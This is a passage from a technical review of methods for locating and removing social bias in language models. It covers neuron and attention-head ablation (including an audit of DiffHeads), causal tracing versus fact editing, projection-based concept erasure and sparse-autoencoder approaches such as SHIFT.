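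Gamboa and colleagues didn't test random neurons as a control, but they did compare their ranking with one that picks out neurons active mainly on text with one kind of bias. That ranking selected more neurons, at least 747 on average for each kind of bias, yet suppressing them reduced bias by only 20% in Llama, 5% in Olmo and 1% in Gemma. So disturbing many neurons isn't enough by itself to reduce bias much. The main figures may still overstate the effect somewhat, as with the ten occupations in the GenderBias-VL test, because they cover only the 150 stereotypes on which each unedited model was most biased.

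Unlike in BERT, the neurons for different biases overlapped considerably, with pairs of biases sharing between 11% and 81% of their 500 neurons. Pairs of languages shared only 7% to 31%, and the overlap was lowest for pairs that included Filipino. An edit based on English prompts could therefore leave much of the bias in other languages in place. In Llama, most of the selected neurons were in the last two layers, just before the output. Neurons in these layers may help produce answers of any kind, which would explain why the model also lost so much knowledge when they were removed.

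## Whether a ranking of bias heads measures bias

A lower bias score after ablation doesn't by itself prove that the ranking measures bias. The ablated heads may encode some other property that unfair answers tend to have, such as being short. The ablation may have damaged the model, or ablating almost any heads from the same layers might have lowered the score just as much.

The best example is the DiffHeads method. Its paper reported large gains in fairness, but another researcher later failed to reproduce them and examined what the ranking measures.

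### DiffHeads

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, asked eight language models loaded questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. On average, 51.8% of the answers were unfair when they told the models to answer directly, compared with 9.4% when they added "Let's think step by step". To explain the difference, they proposed that a few attention heads produce the biased answers and stay largely inactive when the model reasons first.

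DiffHeads looks for these heads as follows:

1. Ask the model each question in both styles.
2. Have a second language model label every response as fair or unfair.
3. Score each head on the unfair responses and, separately, on the fair ones.
4. Zero the heads that are among the top k for unfair responses but not for fair ones.

The second model, the judge, labels a refusal to choose between the two groups as fair and a choice as unfair, so "unfair" mostly means that the model being judged chose one of the groups.

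A head's score on one response is

score = average over the response's tokens of max(0, c · v)²

where c is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at that token, and v is a reference direction. If c · v is 2, −1 and 1 at three tokens, the score is (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 1.7. The scores are then standardised within each layer, so that heads in different layers are comparable.

The reference direction is an average of vectors from the response itself, so the score measures how strongly a head pushes towards the answer the model gave. The formula does not refer to groups or stereotypes. Fairness affects the ranking only through the judge's labels, and any other difference between the fair and unfair responses, such as length or wording, can affect it in the same way.

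Han and colleagues tested the edit on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,516 questions about race, gender, occupation, religion, age and culture. The table shows the percentage of unfair direct answers. The two-turn version splits each question across two messages.

| Model and dialogue | Unedited | Random heads zeroed | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
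| Qwen, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

Unfairness fell by an average of 49.4% across the four cases, and finding the heads in Qwen took only 6.4 seconds. However, in three of the four cases, asking the unedited model to reason step by step produced fewer unfair answers than the edit. In the two-turn Qwen case, 5.9% of answers were unfair with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 53.6% after the edit.

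Han and colleagues tested the edited models on programming, mathematics and general knowledge to see whether the edits had damaged other abilities. Programming scores hardly changed. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% in mathematics and from 58.8% to 52.1% on knowledge questions, and Qwen lost about two points on each. Han and colleagues describe this as almost no impact, which is hard to accept for Llama because it lost more than a tenth of its knowledge score. The tests also don't measure whether the edited models still wrote sensible answers to the fairness questions.

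A preliminary experiment fits the hypothesis poorly. Han and colleagues zeroed heads in Qwen's last layer that ranked high for unfair answers. This changed unfairness by up to 18 points for direct answers and up to 60 points for answers with reasoning. Zeroing heads that are inactive during reasoning should have little effect on answers with reasoning, unless the selection picked different heads for the two kinds of answer. They plotted only the size of the change and described it as an increase in unfairness, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the heads makes answers fairer.

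### Response length as an alternative explanation

Alam (2026) repeated the procedure on the same two models in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* and easily reproduced the difference between the prompting styles. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when answering directly and 22.5% with reasoning, compared with 77.8% and 16.7% for Llama.

The heads were harder to interpret because unfair responses, which choose a group, take few words, while fair ones decline to choose and usually explain why. In Qwen, unfair responses averaged 34.5 tokens and fair ones 104.8, so a ranking that separates the two could just be separating short responses from long ones. Alam tested this by building a second map of the heads from the same scores, ignoring the fairness labels and comparing responses above and below the median length.

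Across all heads, the correlation between the two maps was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The sign is negative because heads that score high for unfair responses score low for long ones. Nine of Qwen's ten top "bias heads" were among the ten heads most strongly associated with short responses. Several further checks gave consistent results. For instance, scoring only the first 12 tokens of every response hardly weakened the correlation.

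This evidence suggested that the ranking measures length, but it could not separate length from fairness because the two were correlated in the data. To separate them, Alam gave Qwen the same 60 questions with two additional prompts, one asking for a detailed explanation and the other for one short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, both of which had been scarce. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and correlated their score with length and with the unfair label.

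| Prompt | Labelled responses | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60 | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Think step by step | 40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Explain in detail | 60 | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.03 | 0.73 |

The score's correlation with length was strongly negative under one prompt, near zero under another and positive under a third, while its correlation with the label was positive under every prompt. Under the short-sentence prompt, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score. Pooling all four prompts gave a correlation with length of −0.758, which seems to confirm the length hypothesis but does not reflect these differences between prompts.

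That 1% is weak evidence by itself, because the answers averaged ten tokens and varied too little in length for length to matter much. The correlation of about 0.7 with the label is more informative, because such small differences in length are unlikely to have produced it. Alam had predicted that the heads would follow length and reported that the prediction failed.

### Fairness, group names and the prompt

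Even with length ruled out, the score may measure whether a response names a group rather than whether it is fair. Under Alam's labelling rule, a response counts as unfair only if it names one of the groups. Short refusals, such as a reply that trustworthiness isn't determined by gender, usually name neither. Under the short-sentence prompt, the unfair label matched whether the response named a group in 59 of 60 cases. A head that helps the model write the word "men" would therefore get much the same score as a head that carries a stereotype about men.

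Under that prompt, length and the presence of a group's name together explained 53.4% of the variance, length and the label explained 55.0%, and all three explained 55.8%. Once either the name or the label is in the model, the other adds very little, so these data can't show which one the heads respond to. Alam measured this overlap only for very short answers, and it may be weaker in long ones, where a refusal has room to mention both groups.

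The choice among the four prompts explained 64% of the variance in the score, more than length and the label together (52%). The pattern doesn't follow length, because the score was high under both the short-sentence prompt, which produced the shortest responses, and the step-by-step prompt, which produced the longest, but low under the prompt for a detailed explanation. The prompts differ in wording, position of the instruction and answer format, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the heads respond to.

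DiffHeads compares fair responses with unfair ones, but most of the fair responses come from step-by-step prompts and most of the unfair ones from direct prompts. This is a serious problem because a head that responds to the instruction itself could rank as a bias head without having anything to do with bias.

The evaluation is also circular, because it uses the same kind of label that was used to select the heads. Evaluating on new questions doesn't fix this. If the judge mistakes some surface property for fairness, the top-ranked heads will be ones tied to that property, and ablating them will appear to improve fairness.

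### Ablating the selected heads

Alam then tested whether ablating the heads reduces unfairness, using 80 new questions that covered eight pairs of groups and ten traits. As a control, Alam drew ten layer-matched random sets of heads for each model.

Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the reference direction comes from or how many heads to select, so Alam had to decide both. Taking the top 20 heads on each side left ten to ablate. Alam computed the reference direction once from the final layer and once from each head's own layer. In Qwen, the two resulting sets had only two heads in common.

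| Model | Reference direction | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Unusable answers, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Qwen | Head's own layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama | Head's own layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama | Final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

Three of the four edits left unfairness the same or made it worse. The first changed the total by one answer. In the second, eight answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way. The fourth edit seemed to help, lowering unfairness by 0.127, but 31% of its answers were unusable, and Alam excluded it.

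After ablating random sets, unfairness ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama, excluding three draws that produced too much unusable text. Some random sets reduced unfairness by about 0.1, which none of the usable selected sets did, while others made nearly every answer unfair. A study with a single random draw could make the same edit look excellent or useless. Random ablation also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

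Alam provides partial evidence that the test could detect an effect of ablation. Using the same questions, labels and code, but selecting for the opposite label, Alam picked heads that ranked high for fair responses but not for unfair ones. Ablating them clearly weakened the models' tendency to refuse. Since the judge counts refusals as fair, this result also suggests that the method finds heads involved in refusing, which is different from finding heads that encode stereotypes. In one version for Qwen, ablating the supposed bias heads had much the same effect on refusals, so the two selections don't cleanly separate bias from fairness.

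Changing the prompt had a far larger effect than any of these edits. Alam's questions included an instruction to play a character, and removing it lowered Qwen's unfairness from 0.967 to 0.180 on 61 questions, with no unusable answers.

### Broken output that counts as fair

The excluded Llama edit shows how damage to a model can look like fairness. Of its 80 answers, 32 were unfair, 23 were fair and 25 were unusable. There are at least three ways to turn these counts into a rate.

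| Treatment of the 25 unusable answers | Unfairness |
|---|---|
| Count them as fair | 32/80 = 0.40 |
| Leave them out | 32/55 = 0.58 |
| Count them as unfair | 57/80 = 0.71 |

The unedited model's rate was 0.708. Counting broken answers as fair would make the edit look very successful. Excluding them is better, but it still produces an apparent gain if most of the answers that broke would have been unfair. The last row shows that this could account for the entire improvement.

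On an earlier set of 100 questions, ablating one random set of heads in Qwen reduced unfair answers from 98 to 80. But 18 of the other 20 answers were unclassifiable, so the unfair rate among usable answers was 0.976, almost the same as before. Many of the damaged answers had only small faults, such as a doubled "the". A reader would notice these at once, but a labelling rule that searches for a clear choice can mislabel such an answer as a refusal to choose. Alam made this error in an early version of the analysis and later corrected it.

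Other studies of social bias face the same risk. In the tests of Attention Pruning, the lowest bias score came from a model that random pruning had ruined. Alam notes that such studies mention incoherent text but don't measure how much of it occurs in the answers they score for bias. For example, Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning limits how much pruning worsens perplexity, but measures perplexity on other text. Ma and colleagues are an exception, because they check whether prices are plausible.

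### How much weight the audit can bear

Alam selected heads using 60 questions, whereas Han and colleagues collected 2,516. Even so, rankings from two halves of the data agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.95 or more. The small test set is a bigger limitation. With 80 questions and a rate near 0.76, the sampling error is about 0.09 in either direction, so the test could easily miss a small improvement. It should have detected improvements as large as those Han and colleagues reported in one-turn dialogues, 21 points for Qwen and 29 for Llama.

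Both models ran with their weights compressed to four bits, and Alam didn't check whether this changes the ranking. A rule that reads the first 250 characters of a response, rather than a language model, assigned the labels. The rule agreed with Alam's blind labels on 87% of 120 responses, but no second person labelled them. Ablation made answers longer, which made the rule less reliable. Alam estimated, based on very few responses, that correcting for this would make the edits look worse.

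Qwen's unfairness before the edit also differed between the two studies, at 32% in the original one-turn test and 76% in Alam's. Most importantly, Alam couldn't confirm that either version of the reference direction matches the original code. Since the two versions select such different heads, a third version might select heads that work.

The size of the original effect also counts in its favour. Llama's unfairness fell by 29 points, while none of Alam's usable random draws lowered it by more than about 11. Luck in choosing the heads is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, unless the original edit removed many more heads than Alam's draws did. Damaged answers or a bias in the judge could still explain it. As of early December 2026, Han and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. Releasing their list of heads and the edited models' answers would be the quickest way to settle the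 matter.

The audit casts more doubt on what the ranking means than on whether DiffHeads can lower its own score, and it doesn't show that attention heads carry no bias. Its criticism applies most directly to methods that sort a model's free-form responses by a judge's label. Methods that compare pairs of sentences differing only in a group word avoid the problem of length but have a similar one, because a head that responds to the word itself will look like one that responds to a stereotype.

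### Locating a fact and editing it

A related dispute concerns whether knowing where a model stores something helps one to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the vectors inside the network.
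2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows the answer.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original vectors at one place in the network.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" comes back.

In this example, noise reduced the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the vectors in some layers raised it to 0.4, that would recover about 43% of the loss, and we would conclude that those layers carry much of the fact.

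Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same layer. The correlation was near zero in most layers and −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

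ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little of the variation for other editing methods and other measures of success. Even when the goal was to erase a fact, which is closer to ablation, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to. Because all layers write to one residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributed. Tracing reveals where the information is, which is not necessarily where an edit can most easily change the answer.

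Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for attention heads. They selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a language model, because a simple classifier could use those heads' outputs to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much less well. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well as the selected one. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five, none of them highly ranked, at which an edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

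The selected heads stood out from random heads under one kind of edit but not under another, so beating random heads doesn't prove that a behaviour resides only in the selected heads. This result applies less directly to ablation, because a trained edit can add the needed information at almost any head, whereas zeroing a head can only remove what that head supplies.

The main evidence on the other side comes from image models. Shah and colleagues cite the work on facts but argue that their own edits support the opposite view, since ablating the components chosen by COAR changed predictions as intended. The two findings are compatible. COAR scores a component by the effect of ablating it, so the ranking and the edit involve the same intervention. Causal tracing restores information in a damaged run, whereas ROME changes the model's weights to alter a fact. A ranking is more likely to be useful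 when it measures the effect of the edit that will follow, although this doesn't make it a ranking of bias.

The choice of what to locate also matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that edits are more robust when they target where a model retrieves a fact rather than the components that turn the fact into an answer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating particular attention heads removes particular capabilities, but *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that locating components helps mainly with factual knowledge in MLP layers, and less with skills that depend on attention heads. If so, rankings of heads need especially careful controls.

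Most of these studies can't check whether the location was right. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this by fixing in advance which parameters store a piece of knowledge. It points out that testing one ranking against another shows only whether they agree. Even a correct location may not be enough to choose an intervention. In a controlled experiment in *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), accurately identifying the planted location didn't predict which intervention would work better.

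### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have found bias heads should compare them with at least ten layer-matched random sets of the same size and report the full range. Even ten is low, because selected heads that are no better than random ones would beat all n random sets with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 9% for ten sets and 5% for 19. Basile and colleagues used ten sets in *Head Pursuit*, so this is feasible.

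The study should also report how many answers were fair, unfair and unusable, for the selected heads and for every random set. These counts have to come from the questions used to measure bias, because a model can do well on a mathematics test and still write broken answers about social groups. Calculating the rate twice, with all unusable answers counted first as fair and then as unfair, shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

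Researchers can test what the ranking measures by building alternative rankings from the same scores, based on length, the prompt or the presence of a group's name. If an alternative closely matches the original, the original may be measuring that feature instead of bias. But Alam's work on length shows that even a correlation of −0.95 can point to the wrong cause, so researchers then need new examples in which the suspected cause and the fairness label vary independently. They can avoid some of these problems by using the same prompt for fair and unfair responses, or by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers instead of letting the model write freely. The final evaluation should use a measure of bias that wasn't used to choose the heads.

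A finding of no effect also needs checks. In two of Alam's early runs, the code for zeroing the heads had silently stopped working, and the results looked just like those of an ablation that has no effect. Alam then confirmed before each run that the ablation changed the model's output, and used the heads selected on the opposite label to show that the test could detect an effect. The whole audit took an estimated 40 hours or less on a single free GPU, so a small compute budget is no reason to omit these controls.

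## Removing a direction or a learned feature instead of a whole component

An attention head in BERT or GPT-2 outputs a vector of 64 numbers for each token. Perhaps only a few directions in that space carry information about gender, while others help the model with grammar or keeping track of who is who. Zeroing the head discards them all. A more selective edit removes only the gender directions and keeps the rest of the output.

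The standard way to do this is projection. If the rows of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one, the edited output is

x′ = x − VᵀV x

Vx measures how far x extends along each direction. Multiplying by Vᵀ turns those amounts back into a vector, which the edit subtracts from x. Suppose a head outputs x = (2, 1) and the cue lies along (0.6, 0.8). Then Vx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whereas zeroing the head's output would leave (0, 0).

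Projection can still do damage, because it preserves only what is perpendicular to the cue. If a later layer reads a useful property from the first number alone, that number has dropped from 2 to 0.8.

### Projection and zeroing on nearly the same heads

*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compared the two edits in four small language models. Jahan's method, ROBIN, uses pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns, such as "he" and "she". It ranks heads by how sensitive the model's loss on the pronouns is to each head's attention weights. It measures this sensitivity by combining the average gradient with the average squared gradient.

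To find the directions to remove, ROBIN records each selected head's output at the pronoun for up to 400 pairs and subtracts one output in each pair from the other. A singular value decomposition of these differences gives the directions along which they are largest, and ROBIN projects out the top four. Jahan instead zeroed the 20 heads with the highest average gradient. The two rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads in every model, so most of the difference in outcome should come from the edit.

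The WinoBias gap in the table is 100 times the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, whereas the usual WinoBias measure is a difference in accuracy. The perplexities of BERT and DistilBERT come from predicting hidden words, so they aren't comparable with those of the GPT models.

| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, zeroing | Gap, projection | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, zeroing | Perplexity, projection |
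|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

Projection raised perplexity by at most 7.2%, while zeroing raised it by 11% to 147%. Zeroing did the most damage in the two distilled models, which have only 72 heads each, so zeroing 20 removes more than a quarter of them. In BERT and GPT-2, projection also reduced the gap slightly more than zeroing did. This is good evidence that the selected heads have other useful functions, and that removing only four of each head's 64 dimensions mostly preserves them.

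The evidence about bias is weaker. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If damage reduces these to 3% and 1%, the gap falls to 2 points, although the model still prefers "he" by three to one. Some of the improvement that zeroing produced in DistilGPT-2 could have arisen this way. Jahan also used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and didn't compare the edit with removing random directions.

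StereoSet, which covers race, religion and profession as well as gender, gave inconsistent results across models and categories. The overall stereotype score moved slightly further from the ideal of 50 in BERT, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 (from 60.2 to 61.7 in GPT-2 after projection). Making "he" and "she" more equally likely evidently doesn't remove stereotypes in general.

### Erasing a concept from a whole layer

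Projection also works on a layer's entire output, in which case nobody has to choose heads. The best-known method is *LEACE* (2023), which aims to make a concept such as gender invisible to any linear classifier while changing the representation as little as possible. It computes

x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean representation and Σ the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the space so that the representations vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. For a concept with two values, the edit removes at most one direction.

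A variant for cases where each input's label z is known shows most simply what the edit achieves:

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁻¹ (z − mean of z)

If men's biographies average 1 along some direction and women's average 3, with equal numbers of each, the formula adds 1 to the value for each man's biography and subtracts 1 from the value for each woman's. Both groups then average 2, so the covariance with gender is zero.

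The resulting property, linear guardedness, means that no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than the best classifier that ignores the input. This holds for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in most training. The guarantee has several gaps.

A non-linear classifier may still succeed. If the men's values are all close to 0 and the women's are split evenly between values close to −2 and 2, the averages match but the squares differ. In a network, the layers after the edit are non-linear, so the guarantee is most useful just before a final linear classifier.

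*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Suppose there are equally many men and women, every man's value is 0, three quarters of the women have −1 and the rest have 3. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, yet a rule that labels everyone below −0.5 a woman would be right 87.5% of the time. Gender can also remain visible within each occupation. If female nurses score higher than male nurses, and female surgeons score lower than male surgeons by the same amount, the differences cancel overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore considers constraining each class of the task separately.

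When the cue predicts the label, erasing the cue also removes information about the label. In the Waterbirds training set, 85.2% of images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. If bird and background contribute separately to the representation, the average difference between water and land images contains the full background difference plus 84% of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. Erasing that direction would make the model worse at recognising the bird. Estimating the direction from a balanced set avoids this but requires group labels. SPLINCE, a later method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses, keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label while preventing linear classifiers from detecting the concept.

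### Race and gender in hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied the idea to much larger models and a more practical task, deciding whether to interview job applicants. Earlier work had found that simple instructions against discrimination could remove demographic bias. These instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

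Karvonen and Marks found the directions correlated with race and gender using a simple synthetic dataset, then edited the activations while the model ran. They used affine concept editing, which replaces the amount along a direction v with a fixed value m instead of zero:

x′ = x − v (v · x) + m v

If m is the average over the groups, every applicant looks average along that direction. This is mean ablation applied to one direction.

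The edit reduced the difference in interview rates to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all of them, while the models largely kept their performance. It also worked in contexts very different from the synthetic data. Ma and colleagues had much less success with price suggestions when they zeroed neurons chosen on other topics. The tasks and models differ, but the kind of edit could also explain the contrast. Removing the direction for race removes that information from every later computation in any context, whereas the neurons that turn race into a lower price may differ from those that turn it into a rejection.

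The method requires access to a model's activations, which commercial providers don't normally give their customers. It is also only suitable when the model has no legitimate use for the information. A hiring tool shouldn't need an applicant's race, but a general assistant may need to take into account that a patient is a woman.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

Projection requires a researcher to know the cue in advance and to have examples that differ in it. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without labels. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as

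x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction of length one, and each f says how active that direction is on the current input. The b is a constant vector and ε is the reconstruction error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training minimises

‖ε‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

where no f can be negative. The second term keeps most of them at zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation using a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. Many latents respond to a recognisable concept, such as feminine pronouns, whereas neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

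Ablating latent i subtracts fᵢvᵢ, whereas projecting out vᵢ removes everything along that direction. For example, two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and activations 1 and 2 sum to x = (2.2, 1.6). Ablating the first latent leaves (1.2, 1.6), which is the second latent's contribution. Projecting out the first direction leaves (0, 1.6), which also removes the 1.2 that the second latent contributed along that direction. Latents can therefore separate concepts whose directions aren't perpendicular, provided that the autoencoder has assigned the activations correctly.

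### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used latents to remove gender from an occupation classifier. They chose the hardest version of the problem, training on Bias in Bios with only male professors and female nurses. Gender then predicts the label perfectly, and nothing in the training data indicates which of the two properties the classifier should use. Their procedure, SHIFT, works as follows:

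1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations.
2. Estimate how much zeroing each latent would change the classifier's loss, using gradients averaged over ten steps, and keep the latents with large effects.
3. Have a person look at the texts on which each of these latents is most active and the words it promotes, and mark those irrelevant to the task.
4. Zero the marked latents while the model runs.
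5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, using the edited activations.

In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, step 2 left 67 latents, and the researchers marked 55 of them as irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, they marked 43 of 46. The table shows results in per cent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match a guess based on gender alone, so the ideal is 50.

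| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
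| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT performs nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the biased data contain no female professors or male nurses. The new classifier could have learned to use gender again, since gender still predicted every label. It didn't, so whatever gender information remained must have been harder to use than profession. However, retraining changed only the final linear layer, not the language model.

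In Gemma, ablation alone worked much less well. The classifier's answers no longer varied with gender, but accuracy on the worst group was only 50%. The ablation may have biased the classifier towards one profession, which would fit the figures if it recognised nearly all members of that profession and about half of the other. Retraining would correct such a bias, and the full recovery to 95% suggests that ablation had not removed the information about profession.

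The neuron baseline had an advantage, because Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the neurons that contributed most to gender predictions. Even so, ablating as many neurons as latents worked far worse in Pythia and was useless in Gemma. They had also tried to choose neurons by inspection but gave up because they could interpret almost none. Ablating equal numbers may not be a fair comparison, though, since a cue might be spread over hundreds of neurons and still occupy a few directions.

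Random latents are a weak control. If the researchers drew them from the whole dictionary, which has about 600,000 latents in Pythia, most would be inactive on any given biography. Drawing them from the 67 influential latents would be a stricter test of the human judgement. Using the balanced data to choose which influential latents to remove gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% in Pythia and 56.7% in Gemma. A person choosing from descriptions did better than this automatic method in one model and somewhat worse in the other.

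### Specialised autoencoders and cheaper selection

A general autoencoder may have few latents for the vocabulary of biographies. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used five Bias in Bios examples to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text, then trained Pythia's autoencoders further on that text. Worst-group accuracy after ablation was 88.5% with the further-trained autoencoders and 76.0% with the general ones. After retraining, the two were nearly equal, at 89.5% and 89.0%.

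Even the first difference may not be entirely due to the autoencoder. Muhamed and colleagues chose latents automatically using the balanced data and tuned how many to ablate, but their figures for the general autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues got when a person chose the latents. If they took those figures from the earlier paper, the comparison combines the effect of a better autoencoder with the effect of a different way of choosing latents.

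Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, made the selection cheaper. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the latents' activations at one layer and fits a linear model that predicts the label, choosing the weights a to minimise

prediction loss + λ × sum of |aᵢ|

The penalty sets most weights to zero. A person then inspects the latents with the largest weights and marks those related to gender. Excluding manual inspection, finding the candidates took 37 seconds in Pythia and 107 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 258 and 908 for SHIFT.

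| Method, in Gemma-2-9B | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |

The concept bottleneck trains a classifier without ablating anything. The classifier's only inputs are measures of how similar a biography's representation is to each concept on a chosen list, so leaving gender off the list greatly reduces its influence on the prediction. The concept bottleneck matched the best edited classifier on the worst group, and it did much better than either ablation method did without retraining. For a classifier with a narrow purpose, choosing which concepts it can use can be simpler than finding and removing unwanted ones.

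### A standard score for removing spurious correlations

SHIFT results depend on the autoencoder, so researchers turned the procedure into a test of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, and also tried a version with no judge at all. That version trains a separate linear classifier, with weights p, to predict gender, and scores each latent by

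(v · p) × (mean activation on one gender − mean activation on the other)

The method then ablates the latents with the largest absolute scores. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the version without the filter is a reasonable substitute that uses far fewer resources. The method requires gender labels, which a person doing SHIFT does not need.

The spurious correlation removal score is the share of the possible improvement that an ablation achieves:

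S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is accuracy on balanced data. Applying the formula to the SHIFT results above gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma before retraining. Ablating neurons scores 0.44 in Pythia and −0.10 in Gemma.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) computed this score for more than 200 autoencoders, using four pairs of occupations and four pairs of product categories. For the products, the misleading cue was whether a review was positive. In the main results, which ablate 20 latents, larger dictionaries did worse with most autoencoder designs. This is probably because general latents split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, so 20 latents cover less of a concept such as "female".

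Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific concepts at the same time, scored highest in Gemma-2-2B and usually improved with size. They had no such advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M. Better reconstruction also didn't predict a better result on this score, so a dictionary that describes activations more accurately isn't necessarily better for removing a cue.

The only damage the score measures is to the classification of professions or products. It is also computed from stored activations at a single layer, so it does not include how later layers would respond to the ablation.

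### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked for a specific side effect in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to assign a gender or race to names, which often has a right answer, and to professions, which doesn't. An ideal edit would make the answers about professions more even without reducing accuracy on names. For professions they measured bias as

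KL = sum over groups c of P(c) log( P(c) / R(c) )

where P is the distribution of the model's answers and R gives every group an equal share. They ranked latents by their estimated effect on the answer, or by how strongly their activation correlated with a group, and zeroed the top 100 in each layer.

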